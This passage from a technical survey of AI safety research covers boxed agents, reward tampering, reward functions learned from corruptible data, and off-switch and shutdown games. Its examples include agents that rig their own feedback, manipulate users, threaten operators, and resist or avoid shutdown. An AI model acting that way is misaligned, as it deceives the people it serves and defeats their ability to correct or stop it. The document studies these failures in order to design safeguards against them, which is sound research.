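Cohen and colleagues prove two kinds of result, the first about ability. If the agent's classes contain the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and its priors have finite entropy (a limited total amount of uncertainty), BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor. Like BayesExp, it eventually all but stops exploring, so the mentor's episodes become rare.

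The safety result also requires that the computer be free of tampering and that every non-benign model that predicts accurately enough use more memory during an episode than the true model does. Under these assumptions, the probability that the agent always plans with a benign model from some episode onwards approaches one as β approaches zero.

The guarantee is only probabilistic because a model that uses too much memory may fit chance events better than the true model does. The proof shows that if the true model starts with a thousand times the combined weight of all the models that use more memory, the chance that one of them keeps coming first, however long the agent runs, is less than one in a thousand.

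Reducing β penalizes memory use more harshly, which also lowers the prior weight of the true model, since that model needs memory too. As that weight falls, the proof's upper limit on how much the mentor may have to explore rises. The theorem does not give a time by which the agent will be safe. For the period before then, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect the agent to learn that opening the door ends its rewards well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

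There is little evidence for the crucial assumption about memory. Cohen and colleagues looked at successful agents on a public leaderboard for ten simulated tasks and found that agents for larger environments tended to use wider neural networks. They present this as a proof of concept. Two of the tasks have 24 state dimensions each, but their networks were 400 and 1,600 units wide, so width depends on much more than the size of the environment. The assumption is also about the least memory a model could use, whereas the leaderboard shows the network sizes programmers chose.

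The room must let no information out. The proposed design surrounds a glass cell with layers of near-vacuum and concrete, and if the pressure changes, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. Information can still leave with the operator. BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct, and to get a high reward, it might threaten to cause damage outside. Cohen and colleagues reply that people can correct bad answers by trial and error, and that the operator can defeat a threat by doing nothing after leaving the room. The second reply works only if the operator knows which of their later actions would serve the agent's plan.

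BoMAI could not run on any real computer, because it would have to simulate the whole world under a vast number of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues hope engineers can carry its features over to practical systems.

### Whether trained agents seek reward

The argument from test to intervention is about an idealised agent that plans to maximise expected reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, attribute the same incentive to reinforcement learning generally. Training by reinforcement may not produce agents of this kind. One question in Hear This Idea's podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* is whether trained models really optimise for reward.

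Training with reward strengthens whatever the system was doing when the reward arrived. This need not give the system a model of where rewards come from or a plan to get more of them. A network rewarded only for honest work with an uncovered camera may keep doing that work.

Everitt and colleagues note that tabular Q-learning, which keeps a separate estimate for every state and action, converges in simple settings to the policy that maximises observed reward. The CoastRunners agent learned to circle for points although nobody wanted it to. Neither agent needs to consider hypotheses about its reward. If an agent stumbles on a way to get a corrupt reward during training, training will reinforce that behaviour.

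But a system that learns this way has to come across the tampering first. Q-learning converges only if it keeps trying every action in every state, which would include covering the camera. An agent that plans with a model of the world can predict the advantage of covering the camera without ever having done it, and may do so for the first time after training, when a mistake does more harm. Cohen and Hutter raise the possibility of policymakers banning agents of this second kind when they plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include humans.

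## An agent that learns its reward function from data it can corrupt

BoMAI's operator gave it a number at each step, and the agent tried to make that number large. A designer can instead have the agent learn what people want from richer evidence, such as their choices, corrections and answers to questions. Everitt and Hutter model this with a *reward predictor*, a part of the agent that turns data from people into a reward function. The predictor keeps learning while the agent runs, so people can correct a reward function that was wrong at the start.

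The agent may also be able to corrupt the data. Everitt and Hutter imagine a city that puts an AI in charge of its water, electricity, traffic and public spending, and lets residents submit their preferences through a web page. The AI discovers that it can submit as many preferences as it likes. It approves all of its own actions, including these submissions, and the residents' preferences soon have almost no influence. Whether an agent has a reason to do this depends on which reward function it uses to judge its plans.

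### Judging the future by the present reward function

An agent can plan by predicting the reward signals it will receive and trying to maximise their sum:

u_signal = Σ g^k × r(k)

Here r(k) is the reward at step k and g is the discount factor. Alternatively, it can predict what will happen and score the prediction with the reward function it has now, at step t:

u_present = Σ g^k × R_t(h(k))

where h(k) is the record of actions and observations up to step k.

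Suppose the agent considers replacing its reward function with one that always gives the maximum. An agent that uses u_signal rates this plan as perfect because it predicts maximum reward from then on. An agent that uses u_present predicts what it would do after the replacement, and gives that behaviour a low score under its present reward function. Everitt and Hutter prove that a history with full reward at every step is optimal for the u_present agent only if its present reward function would also give full reward at every step. A penalty for tampering doesn't deter the u_signal agent, because that agent can remove the penalty along with the rest of the function.

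Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to use this method, in 2007, for programs that can rewrite any part of their own code. The method requires an agent that can separate its predictions from its evaluations. An agent that learns only how much reward each action tends to bring, as in Q-learning, has no separate prediction to evaluate. Everitt and Hutter leave open how such an agent could use the method.

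If an agent's reward function changes, the agent will act on the new one from then on. A *corruption-aware* agent accounts for this when it plans. It evaluates a policy π by predicting the consequences of do(policy now = π), including any later change of policy. A *corruption-unaware* agent instead predicts the consequences of do(policy now and at every later step = π), so it ignores the possibility that its policy will change. Only the aware agent has a reason to protect its reward function, because a different one would lead it to act against its present goals.

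### Three ways to use future data

A reward predictor makes the agent's reward function harder to define because the predictor will have more data by the time the predicted events happen. Let h be a predicted record of actions and observations, and let RP(h | d) be the reward that the predictor assigns to h after training on data d. Everitt and Hutter define three reward functions.

The *stationary* reward function uses only the data received so far:

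R_stat(h) = RP(h | past data)

The *dynamic* reward function adds the data that the agent predicts it will receive while following the policy:

R_dyn(h) = RP(h | past data, predicted future data)

The *counterfactual* reward function uses the data that the agent would have received if it had followed some fixed default policy from the start:

R_count(h) = Σ P(d′ | do(default policy), actual and predicted history) × RP(h | d′)

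with the sum running over the possible data d′. The actual and predicted history tells the agent which environment it is probably in, and so what data the default policy would have produced.

In one of their examples, a robot that can make 10 paper clips or 4 pencils in a day asks its supervisor a leading question. The supervisor wants only one of the two products, and the robot considers each equally likely. Each item of the kind she wants is worth 1 point, and items of the other kind are worth nothing. Before starting work, the robot can ask either a neutral question, which she answers truthfully, or a leading question, to which she always answers "paper clips". The reward predictor treats every answer as true.

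With the stationary reward function, an item of either kind scores half a point. A day of paper clips scores 5 whatever the robot asks, so the robot gains nothing from the leading question. With the dynamic function, the robot expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7 from the neutral question and 10 from the leading one. It therefore asks the leading question, even though it knows the answer will be worthless.

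If the default policy for the counterfactual function is to ask the neutral question, the robot's work is scored by the answer the supervisor would have given to that question. The robot's expected reward is 7 if it asks the neutral question, because it learns the answer, but only 5 if it asks the leading question, because it then has to guess.

| Reward function | Neutral question | Leading question |
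|---|---|---|
| Stationary, corruption-unaware agent | 5 | 5 |
| Stationary, corruption-aware agent | 3.5 | 5 |
| Dynamic, with a predictor that believes every answer | 7 | 10 |
| Counterfactual | 7 | 5 |

The corruption-aware agent in the second row resists learning. It knows that if the supervisor says "pencils", it will switch to making pencils, and its current reward function gives 4 pencils only 2 points. Asking the neutral question is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 2 = 3.5, less than the 5 it can expect if it asks nothing. Everitt and Hutter warn against this combination because such an agent has an incentive to keep new data from reaching its reward predictor, and could do so by incapacitating the people who provide the data.

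The corruption-unaware agent in the first row doesn't resist learning, but it has no reason to seek information either. It is also *time-inconsistent*, meaning it may abandon its own plans. For example, it can plan to make paper clips all day, ask the neutral question for no particular reason, and then make pencils. It also doesn't expect to be corrected. Everitt and Hutter describe an agent that has worked out that people disapprove of stealing, although its reward predictor hasn't learned this yet. With a stationary reward function, the agent steals until people notice and correct it, whereas with a dynamic one it may never start, because it predicts the correction.

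The counterfactual function uses such predictions without rewarding corruption, and the agent has no conflict with its future self. Its weakness is that it depends on the default policy. If that policy would never have led to data about pencils, the robot can't learn about them by asking, because the answer to its own question doesn't count as training data. Everitt and Hutter suggest a default policy that acts at random or seeks knowledge, so that it would encounter many kinds of data. The agent also has to simulate what would have happened under the default policy, in principle at every step.

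### How an agent can train its predictor to approve

The robot might have other reasons for corrupting its data. For instance, it might unplug the supervisor's keyboard because it needs the socket. Everitt and Hutter call an incentive to corrupt data *direct* if the agent gains from the data's effect on the reward predictor, and *indirect* otherwise.

An agent has a direct incentive to corrupt its data if it values two policies differently when they produce different data but lead to the same actions and observations with the same probabilities, in every environment and for every possible true reward function. Ordinarily, an agent can't change the data without changing its actions, so for this comparison the policy chooses how to corrupt the data separately from its normal action.

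Under the first of the two policies, the robot could ask the neutral question and then make paper clips whatever the answer. Under the second, it could ask the leading question and then make paper clips. The choice of question counts as the corruption. The dynamic function values these policies at 5 and 10, so the robot has a direct incentive. The stationary function values both at 5 because it doesn't use future data. The counterfactual function also values both at 5, because the data that count are the same under both policies. Everitt and Hutter prove that the stationary function never creates a direct incentive in corruption-unaware agents, and that the counterfactual function never creates one in corruption-unaware or corruption-aware agents.

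The paper's own example of the failure uses a reward predictor that works like a table. Each entry in the data pairs a history with a reward. Given a history, the predictor returns the most recent reward listed for it, or the average of all listed rewards if the history isn't in the table. Suppose every history has a true reward below 1/2, and the data are accurate unless the agent corrupts them.

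An honest policy leaves the table alone. Every listed reward is below 1/2, and so is their average, so the predictor never returns more than 1/2. With weights 1, g, g² and so on, the policy's value is at most

1/2 + g/2 + g²/2 + ... = 1 / (2(1 − g))

A corrupting policy takes the same actions but adds an entry at each step that gives the current history a reward of 1. The predictor returns the new entry every time, and the policy's value is

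1 + g + g² + ... = 1 / (1 − g)

With g = 0.9, the corrupting policy is worth 10 and the honest policy at most 5. The agent does no more useful work under the corrupting policy, so the extra value comes only from the false entries.

Real predictors may be harder to corrupt than a table. If people have taught the predictor that tampering is bad, the agent may lose reward when it first tampers. But Everitt and Hutter think that a long enough series of false data would corrupt many practical predictors, and that the later rewards could outweigh the early losses. Slower learning would make the predictor harder to corrupt, but would also delay genuine corrections.

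### Why a Bayesian agent cannot plan to change its own mind

The dynamic function goes wrong for the robot because the robot and its predictor use different beliefs. The robot knows that the supervisor will say "paper clips" regardless of what she wants, but the predictor treats her answer as evidence about her preferences. If both used the same beliefs, the robot would have no such difference to exploit.

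Everitt and Hutter therefore consider a single Bayesian reasoner, whose beliefs P cover both the environment and the true reward function R. It scores a history by averaging over the candidate reward functions:

RP(h | d) = Σ P(R | h, d) × R(h)

Like the robot with the parcel scanners, this agent can expect to learn, but it can't expect its belief to move in a chosen direction. If it asks the leading question, for instance, it already knows what answer it will get, so it learns nothing from the answer.

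Their theorem applies this property to whole policies. Leaving out the discounting, and taking everything as conditional on the past, the value of a policy π at some future step is

Σ P(h, d | do(π)) × Σ P(R | h, d) × R(h)

= Σ P(h, d, R | do(π)) × R(h)

= Σ P(h, R | do(π)) × R(h)

= Σ P(R) × P(h | R, do(π)) × R(h)

The second line combines the agent's forecast with its belief about R into one joint probability, which is possible only because both come from the same P. The data d no longer affect the score R(h), so they sum out in the third line. The last line follows because the true reward function isn't downstream of the policy, so do(π) can't change P(R).

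If two policies differ only in the data they produce, then by assumption P(h | R, do(π)) is the same for both, and so is everything else in the last line. The agent therefore values them equally and has no direct incentive to corrupt its data. This holds whether or not the agent is corruption-aware. It also holds for the dynamic reward function, so the agent can anticipate learning without having a direct incentive to distort it.

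### What the theorem leaves open

The proof compares only policies that lead to the same actions for every true reward function. Everitt and Hutter admit that this is "somewhat contrived", because an agent with better information would normally act on it. If the robot makes paper clips regardless of the answer, the neutral and leading questions are both worth 5. If it can respond to the answer, the neutral question is worth 7 and the leading one is still worth 5.

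Here the agent does better with honest data because it is more informative, and Everitt and Hutter expect this to be common but not universal. A desire for information can itself be dangerous. In the paper that replaced the 2018 report, Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcibly interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the interrogation produces informative data.

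The theorem also concerns what the agent expects, which may be wrong. Suppose the single reasoner mistakenly believes that the supervisor answers leading questions truthfully. It then expects 7 from either question and has no preference between them. If it happens to ask the leading one, it will become certain that she wants paper clips, even though it never planned to deceive itself. If she wants pencils, it will then make nothing of value.

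Experience may not correct this mistake. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes the true reward function, so it can't learn from data how people's answers depend on that function. The designer has to specify that connection. One proposal assumes that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, but data that the agent has tampered with may not fit this assumption.

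For the same reason, the agent may come to prefer histories that seem good according to corrupt data. If its only data are reward signals, it may settle in a corrupt state, as the CR agent did, even though it has no direct incentive to corrupt anything. Decoupled data can help here too.

Indirect incentives can also become self-reinforcing. Everitt and Hutter describe an action that makes the next batch of data assign full reward to repeating the action. An agent with a stationary reward function has no direct incentive to take this action, because it ignores future data when it plans. But if it takes the action once by accident, the false data become past data, and the agent may repeat the action forever.

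Earlier data that give the corrupting action a reward of zero can deter the agent from trying it, and plenty of data about its later consequences can deter the agent from repeating it. However, the paper notes that one can always define a more drastic action that overwrites enough of this data to start the loop anyway. If corruption doesn't reinforce itself, the agent will eventually stop, and people can then use the restored channel to correct the agent.

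Rohin Shah, reviewing the report in the Alignment Newsletter, nevertheless called the single Bayesian agent "the clear winner" among the designs and said its only drawback was the amount of computation it needs. He was more worried about how much such guarantees depend on how the situation is modelled. For example, if he thinks better after a night's sleep, a modeller could describe the change as a corruption of his policy, or as the result of a fixed policy that takes his tiredness as an input.

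### Testing a policy before following it

Engineers may prefer to build the reward predictor as a separate component, perhaps with its own neural network. In that case its beliefs, written Q, can differ from the agent's beliefs P, and the agent can again exploit the difference. Everitt and Hutter propose a *corruption test* to prevent this. The agent may follow a policy π only if, for every candidate reward function R,

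Q(R | past) = Σ P(future | past, do(π)) × Q(R | past, future)

The left side is the predictor's current belief in R, and the right side is the belief the agent expects the predictor to hold after the agent has followed π. The neutral question meets this condition, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The leading question doesn't, because the agent knows that it will move the predictor's belief in "paper clips" from 0.5 to 1. Under a slightly stricter version of the condition, which must hold for each possible sequence of actions and observations, the agent provably has no direct incentive to corrupt its data.

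The test can also block honest learning. Suppose the robot overhears the supervisor say that she wants pencils, but the predictor doesn't update on this. The robot now knows that the neutral question will move the predictor's belief in "paper clips" from 0.5 to 0, so the question fails the test. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that when the agent can predict the predictor perfectly, there may be no policy that passes. One remedy is to compare the expected belief with what it would be under a default policy. If the default is to ask the neutral question, it passes again.

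In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Everitt and Hutter had already tried a similar restriction on a simpler agent. It takes one action, arrives in a state s, and receives a reward r, which it uses as evidence about an unknown utility function. The agent makes two forecasts of the reward. B(r | s) is the probability that its sensor will report r, and C(r | s) is the probability that r is the state's true utility. The agent may take an action only if the two forecasts match in every state the action might lead to.

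In their chess example, the agent can reach a neutral position, which is worth 0, or lose. It gives probability 2/3 to a utility function under which losing is worth −1, and 1/3 to one under which losing is worth 1. Without the restriction, its best plan is to lose and make its sensor report 1. Only the second utility function fits that report, so the agent becomes certain that losing is good and assigns the plan a value of 1.

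The restriction rules this plan out, because B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1 while C gives it only 1/3. Losing with an honest sensor is allowed, but it is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent goes for the neutral position. In general, Everitt and Hutter prove that an allowed action leaves the expected belief about utility unchanged, and that the restricted agent chooses the allowed action with the highest value of

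Σ B(s | a) × C(u) × u(s)

where a is the action and u runs over the utility functions. The reported reward has dropped out. Without the restriction, the agent assigns every action the same value as an ordinary reward maximiser would, so learning a utility function from rewards doesn't remove the incentive to tamper by itself.

They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, some of which had faulty sensors. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state where the sensor reported the maximum. The restricted agent chose only from states that passed the test, and under most settings all of these had accurate sensors. To set the agent up, the experimenters had to identify two states with accurate sensors, from which the agent could work out C.

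The restriction still allows some tampering. In the neutral chess position, a sensor stuck at 0 passes the test because an accurate sensor would also report 0. The agent may therefore jam the sensor, though it has no reason to. The proof also covers only a single action followed by a single reward, and the designer has to supply forecasts that agree whenever the sensor is accurate.

### Rigging and influencing

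The corruption test allows or forbids individual policies. A designer could instead look for a learning process that no policy can bias. Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg (2020) define two properties of such a process in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*.

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's policy can change the reward function it expects to end up with. The predictor that treats every answer as true is riggable, because asking the leading question raises the expected probability of "paper clips" from 0.5 to 1. A process is *uninfluenceable* if it amounts to learning a fact about the environment. Each environment then fixes the probabilities of the reward functions, and the agent's actions affect only how much it learns about which environment it is in. Any other process is *influenceable*.

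An agent can influence a learning process even when it can't rig it. Suppose the workshop has two owners. One wants paper clips and the other wants pencils, but the robot doesn't know which owner wants which. It has time to ask only one of them, and the predictor uses that owner's answer. The chance of "paper clips" is 0.5 whichever owner the robot asks, so it can't rig the process. But it does influence the process, because its choice of owner determines what it will be told to make.

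The robot could also rig the process if it could get a hint that correctly identifies the paper-clip owner 80% of the time. It would ask the owner the hint points to, end up with "paper clips" with probability 0.8, and expect a score of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8 instead of 7. The designer could make the process uninfluenceable by fixing its target as, say, what the senior owner wants. The junior owner's answer would then count only as evidence about the senior owner's wishes.

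Armstrong and colleagues show that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and that the converse holds if the agent's class of environments is rich enough. They also show that a riggable process can lead an agent to choose a policy that is worse than another available policy by every reward function it considers.

This can happen to the paper-clip robot if asking any question takes 40% of the day. After asking the leading question, it has time to make 6 paper clips, and it values this plan at 6. Without asking, it could make 7 paper clips and a pencil, which would be better for the supervisor whether she wants paper clips or pencils. But the robot values that plan at only 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 = 4, because the predictor would still assign each possibility a probability of 0.5. The robot values its best plan without a question at 5, so it asks the leading question.

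### What the later paper kept

The 2021 revision of the reward-tampering paper keeps most of the 2018 designs under new names. Everitt and colleagues call evaluation by the present reward function *current-RF optimisation*, and use "TI" for time-inconsistency. The corruption test does not appear. They try the remaining designs on the grid of rocks and diamonds, where the initial settings wrongly reward rocks and a visit to the user corrects them:

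| 2018 design | Name in 2021 | Behaviour in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Present reward function, corruption-aware | TI-considering | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Present reward function, corruption-unaware | TI-ignoring | Neither avoids the user nor changes the settings, and collects diamonds |
| Single Bayesian reasoner | Direct learning | Visits the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
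| Counterfactual reward function | Counterfactual RF | Predicts how the user would have corrected the settings, and collects diamonds |

The counterfactual agent's default policy is to go to the user and stay there. It must also have learned beforehand how the user corrects the settings.

Everitt and colleagues group the last two designs as "uninfluenceable learning". They use "uninfluenceable" for any process whose expected output doesn't depend on the agent's actions, which is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call "unriggable".

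The later paper replaces the comparison of contrived policies with an argument from the causal diagram. For the single Bayesian reasoner, every path from the user's data to a reward passes through the agent's own later actions, so the agent can gain from influencing the data only by making them more informative. The argument assumes that the data affect the world only through the agent, carry no information about how the world works beyond the intended reward function, and do not directly affect the rewards.

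These assumptions can fail in practice. For example, if people or other machines can read an agent's reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

Direct learning can also go wrong when the user's corrections are genuine. If the designer has misjudged how corrections relate to what people want, the agent may treat a correction as uninformative and ignore it. A counterfactual agent may ignore a correction that the user wouldn't have made under the default policy. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining designs, so that the agent plans for what it will learn about its reward function but ignores the possibility that someone will change the learning process itself. It then has no reason to prevent such a change. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with one that always returns the current reward function,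 and the agent then behaves like the TI-ignoring agent in the table.

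## An agent unsure whether to let itself be switched off

People may still be able to switch off an agent that has learned the wrong thing from them. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that an agent may want to keep its off switch if it is unsure what people want.

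Their game has a human, a robot and one plan, which is worth U to the human. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can carry out the plan without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch, which yields U.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
- It can propose the plan and wait. The human then either allows the plan, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

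The robot's only aim is to maximise the human's utility, so the game is a simple case of *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* (CIRL). *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines CIRL as a game where a human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows the parameter that determines it. The robot has a prior over that parameter and learns about it from the human's actions. The robot is like the single Bayesian reasoner that learned its reward function from data, except that it now learns from a player who also makes choices.

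### What the robot gains by waiting

A human who judges perfectly allows the plan if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting for her is therefore worth the expected value of max(U, 0). Since max(U, 0) is never less than U and never less than 0,

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right side is the best the robot can do without her. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

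Suppose the robot's plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 8 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human will stop the plan if it is bad. If the probability of +10 rises to 0.95, acting is worth 8.5 and waiting 9.5, so the robot still waits, although it gains less by waiting than before.

The robot gains from waiting because the human's decision depends on U. If lightning triggered the off switch 40% of the time, regardless of the plan, waiting with the first plan would be worth 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that can't learn more about its reward function can replace its uncertainty with an average without changing its behavior. In the off-switch game, the robot can't rely on the average alone,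 because the human's decision is an observation that can change its estimate of U.

If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from waiting over the best alternative is

σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope is the rate at which the probability that the human allows the plan rises with U. A correction is a decision that overrides what the robot would have done alone. The second term is what the robot would lose if it were overruled equally often but at random. If the human judges perfectly, the gain is 0.08 when μ and σ are both 1. Doubling only σ raises the gain to 0.40, while doubling only μ cuts it to less than 0.01.

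### A human who makes mistakes

Now suppose the human makes the right decision only 80% of the time, whether the plan is good or bad. For the robot that gives the plan a 0.95 chance of being good, waiting is worth

0.95 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 20 = 7.4

This is less than the 8.5 it expects from acting, so it overrides her. On average, the agent gains 0.8 by waiting because she stops some bad plans, but loses 1.9 because she also stops some good ones.

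| Chance that the plan is good | Act | Switch off | Wait for a perfect judge | Wait for a judge who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

With this human, the robot waits only if it puts the chance that its plan is good between 1/3 and 8/9. It switches itself off below that range and acts without waiting above it. A robot that is certain of U has no reason to wait for a human who might make a mistake.

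Overriding the human can be the right decision. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. Their formulas for human error assume that the robot's belief is normally distributed and that the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes such assumptions as typically unrealistic and drops them. It shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, for any belief and any pattern of human error.

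A designer could try to make the robot wait by making it less confident than the evidence warrants. If plans are good 95% of the time but the robot thinks the figure is 60%, it will wait for the 80% judge and earn 7.4 instead of 8.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same trade-off in their calculations. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

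They also acknowledge that in their game the human is the robot's only source of information about U. Suppose the robot could disable its switch, run a test that reveals whether the plan is good but uses up 0.5 units of utility, then decide for itself. With the 0.6 plan, this is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5, compared with 3.2 for waiting for the 80% judge. The robot starts out just as uncertain as before, but it now does better by disabling the switch because it can get the information without her.

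### When the robot's own model is wrong

These results assume that the robot's beliefs are sound. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asks what happens if a programmer has made a mistake in them.

In Carey's first game, the human recommends one of two actions and the robot chooses. The safe action is worth 1. The risky one is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which, so it is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot believe that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because both values are greater than 1. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the human loses 50, which lowers the expected value of the game by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever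 she recommends.

Carey then lets the human order a shutdown before the risky action produces its reward. The faulty robot ignores the order. It is uncertain about θ, but it thinks that continuing is worth at least 2 whatever θ is and that shutting down is worth 0, so it attributes the order to human error.

Programmers could force the robot to obey the order. The human can then recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. She earns 1 in the 90% of cases where the robot works properly and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can find a route where no order can reach it, it takes that route, because it thinks she would order a shutdown only by mistake and the route removes that small risk.

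Rewarding the robot for shutting down doesn't solve the problem. If the reward is large, even a robot with no fault shuts itself down, and the human gets nothing. In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed *utility indifference*, which sets the reward equal to the utility the robot would have expected from continuing. Carey finds that a simple version works if avoiding the button slightly lowers the robot's utility, and fails if avoiding it slightly raises that utility, for instance because the robot can put the button's hardware to another use.

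Carey also examines a safeguard that Milli and colleagues proposed in 2017. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the model predicts them badly, the robot obeys permanently. This safeguard can fail if the robot can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad, and always performs the bad one when it acts alone. During the trial, the human keeps choosing the good action, which matches the robot's prediction because the robot can't distinguish the two. The robot therefore passes the check and performs the bad action from then on.

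Errors in the robot's model of the human can combine with errors about the plan. Suppose the robot thinks the plan has a 95% chance of being good and the human is right 80% of the time, when the true figures are 60% and 99%. The robot acts alone and gets −2 on average, whereas waiting would have given it about 5.9.

A robot may be unable to infer what a human wants even if she is rational and the robot models her correctly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this limit, which arises when one action is optimal for two different goals. For example, a robot may think it equally likely that a guest wants only tea or that she would be just as happy with coffee and would pick at random. If she asks for tea, the robot's belief that she wants only tea rises to 2/3, and it would rise no higher if she were more rational.

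Carey concludes that the theorems are no substitute for a working shutdown button. People need the button when everything else has failed, including the robot's prior and its reward function. The theorems apply only if the robot is uncertain about everything that could matter, which would take far too much computation. Carey recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that can override the rest of the system. The robot should have no incentive to remove or avoid this module, and a slight incentive to keep it, even if much of its other code is wrong. Carey thinks such a system could probably be described within CIRL.

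### Conditions for a safe shutdown

A later approach sets conditions on what the agent does, whatever its reasons. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use causal influence diagrams in which an agent acts, a human may request a shutdown, and the agent decides how to respond. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls these diagrams *shutdown games*. Three conditions together guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0, the level that counts as neutral:

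- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down with probability one given do(request). The do-operator makes this cover requests that the human would not normally make.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests a shutdown whenever, given what she knows, she should expect continuing to be worse than shutting down.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would have an expected utility of at least 0.

The proof divides the situations the human may face into two groups. When continuing is worse than shutting down, a vigilant human requests a shutdown and an obedient agent complies. In all other situations, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The agent therefore does at least as well overall as if it always shut down. Caution ensures that always shutting down is worth at least 0, so the agent's actual behavior is also worth at least 0.

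Without the caution condition, an agent could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. If it ran the electricity network and shutting it down would cause a blackout, even a vigilant human might have no reason to request a shutdown. Shutting down the agent must also include shutting down any other agents it has created to carry on its work.

Carey and Everitt use the example of a chatbot to show that good results don't prove that people are in control. Half the users would gain 1 from continuing the conversation, and the other half would lose 1. An honest chatbot stops when a user asks, so its average value is 0.5. A second chatbot manipulates every user into asking for the opposite of what is good for them, then does the opposite of what they ask. It therefore shuts down in exactly the right cases and also averages 0.5. But if users came to care only about being obeyed, its average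 would fall to −1.

Uncertainty can rule out this second kind of agent. Carey and Everitt consider an agent that always shuts down when it should, is cautious, controls its own shutdown and doesn't shut down every time. They prove that if it is also uncertain about the human's values, it must keep her vigilant and obey the requests she actually makes. Uncertainty here means that whenever she requests a shutdown, or fails to request one that she should, the agent thinks shutting down might be better. The manipulative chatbot doesn't meet this condition because it can work out what is good for a user by reversing the request, so it is no longer uncertain when it decides whether to obey. The guarantee requires the agent to remain uncertain despite everything else it can learn.

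CIRL is meant to produce an agent that shuts down when it should. Carey and Everitt prove that CIRL does this if the agent controls its own shutdown, the human never requests shutdown needlessly, and the agent, by the time it decides, knows the human's values and everything she has observed. They note that these assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed *causal indifference*, in which the agent plans for both do(request) and do(no request) and ignores any effect it could have on which one occurs. This approach doesn't rely on uncertainty about values. The agent has no incentive to influence the request, and it has a reason not to create helpers that would disobey one. But it also has no incentive to keep the human informed, so she may not know when to make a request.

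Carey and Everitt propose restricting the agent to policies that meet all three conditions. This would work by definition, but vigilance and caution depend on the human's true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could just tell the agent to maximise it. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations instead. For example, AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan to help the human stay vigilant, and penalties for large or irreversible effects could make the agent cautious.

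### What each side knows about the other

The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

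| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0, where it averages +2, and stop it on version 1.0, where it averages −1, for an overall average of 1. The assistant can raise this to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4 by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking the user, even though she is perfectly rational and they want the same thing.

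If either could tell the other everything it had observed, the listener could make every decision, and the average would rise to 2. In general, Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer if the user knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving the user more information or the assistant less can make the assistant defer less.

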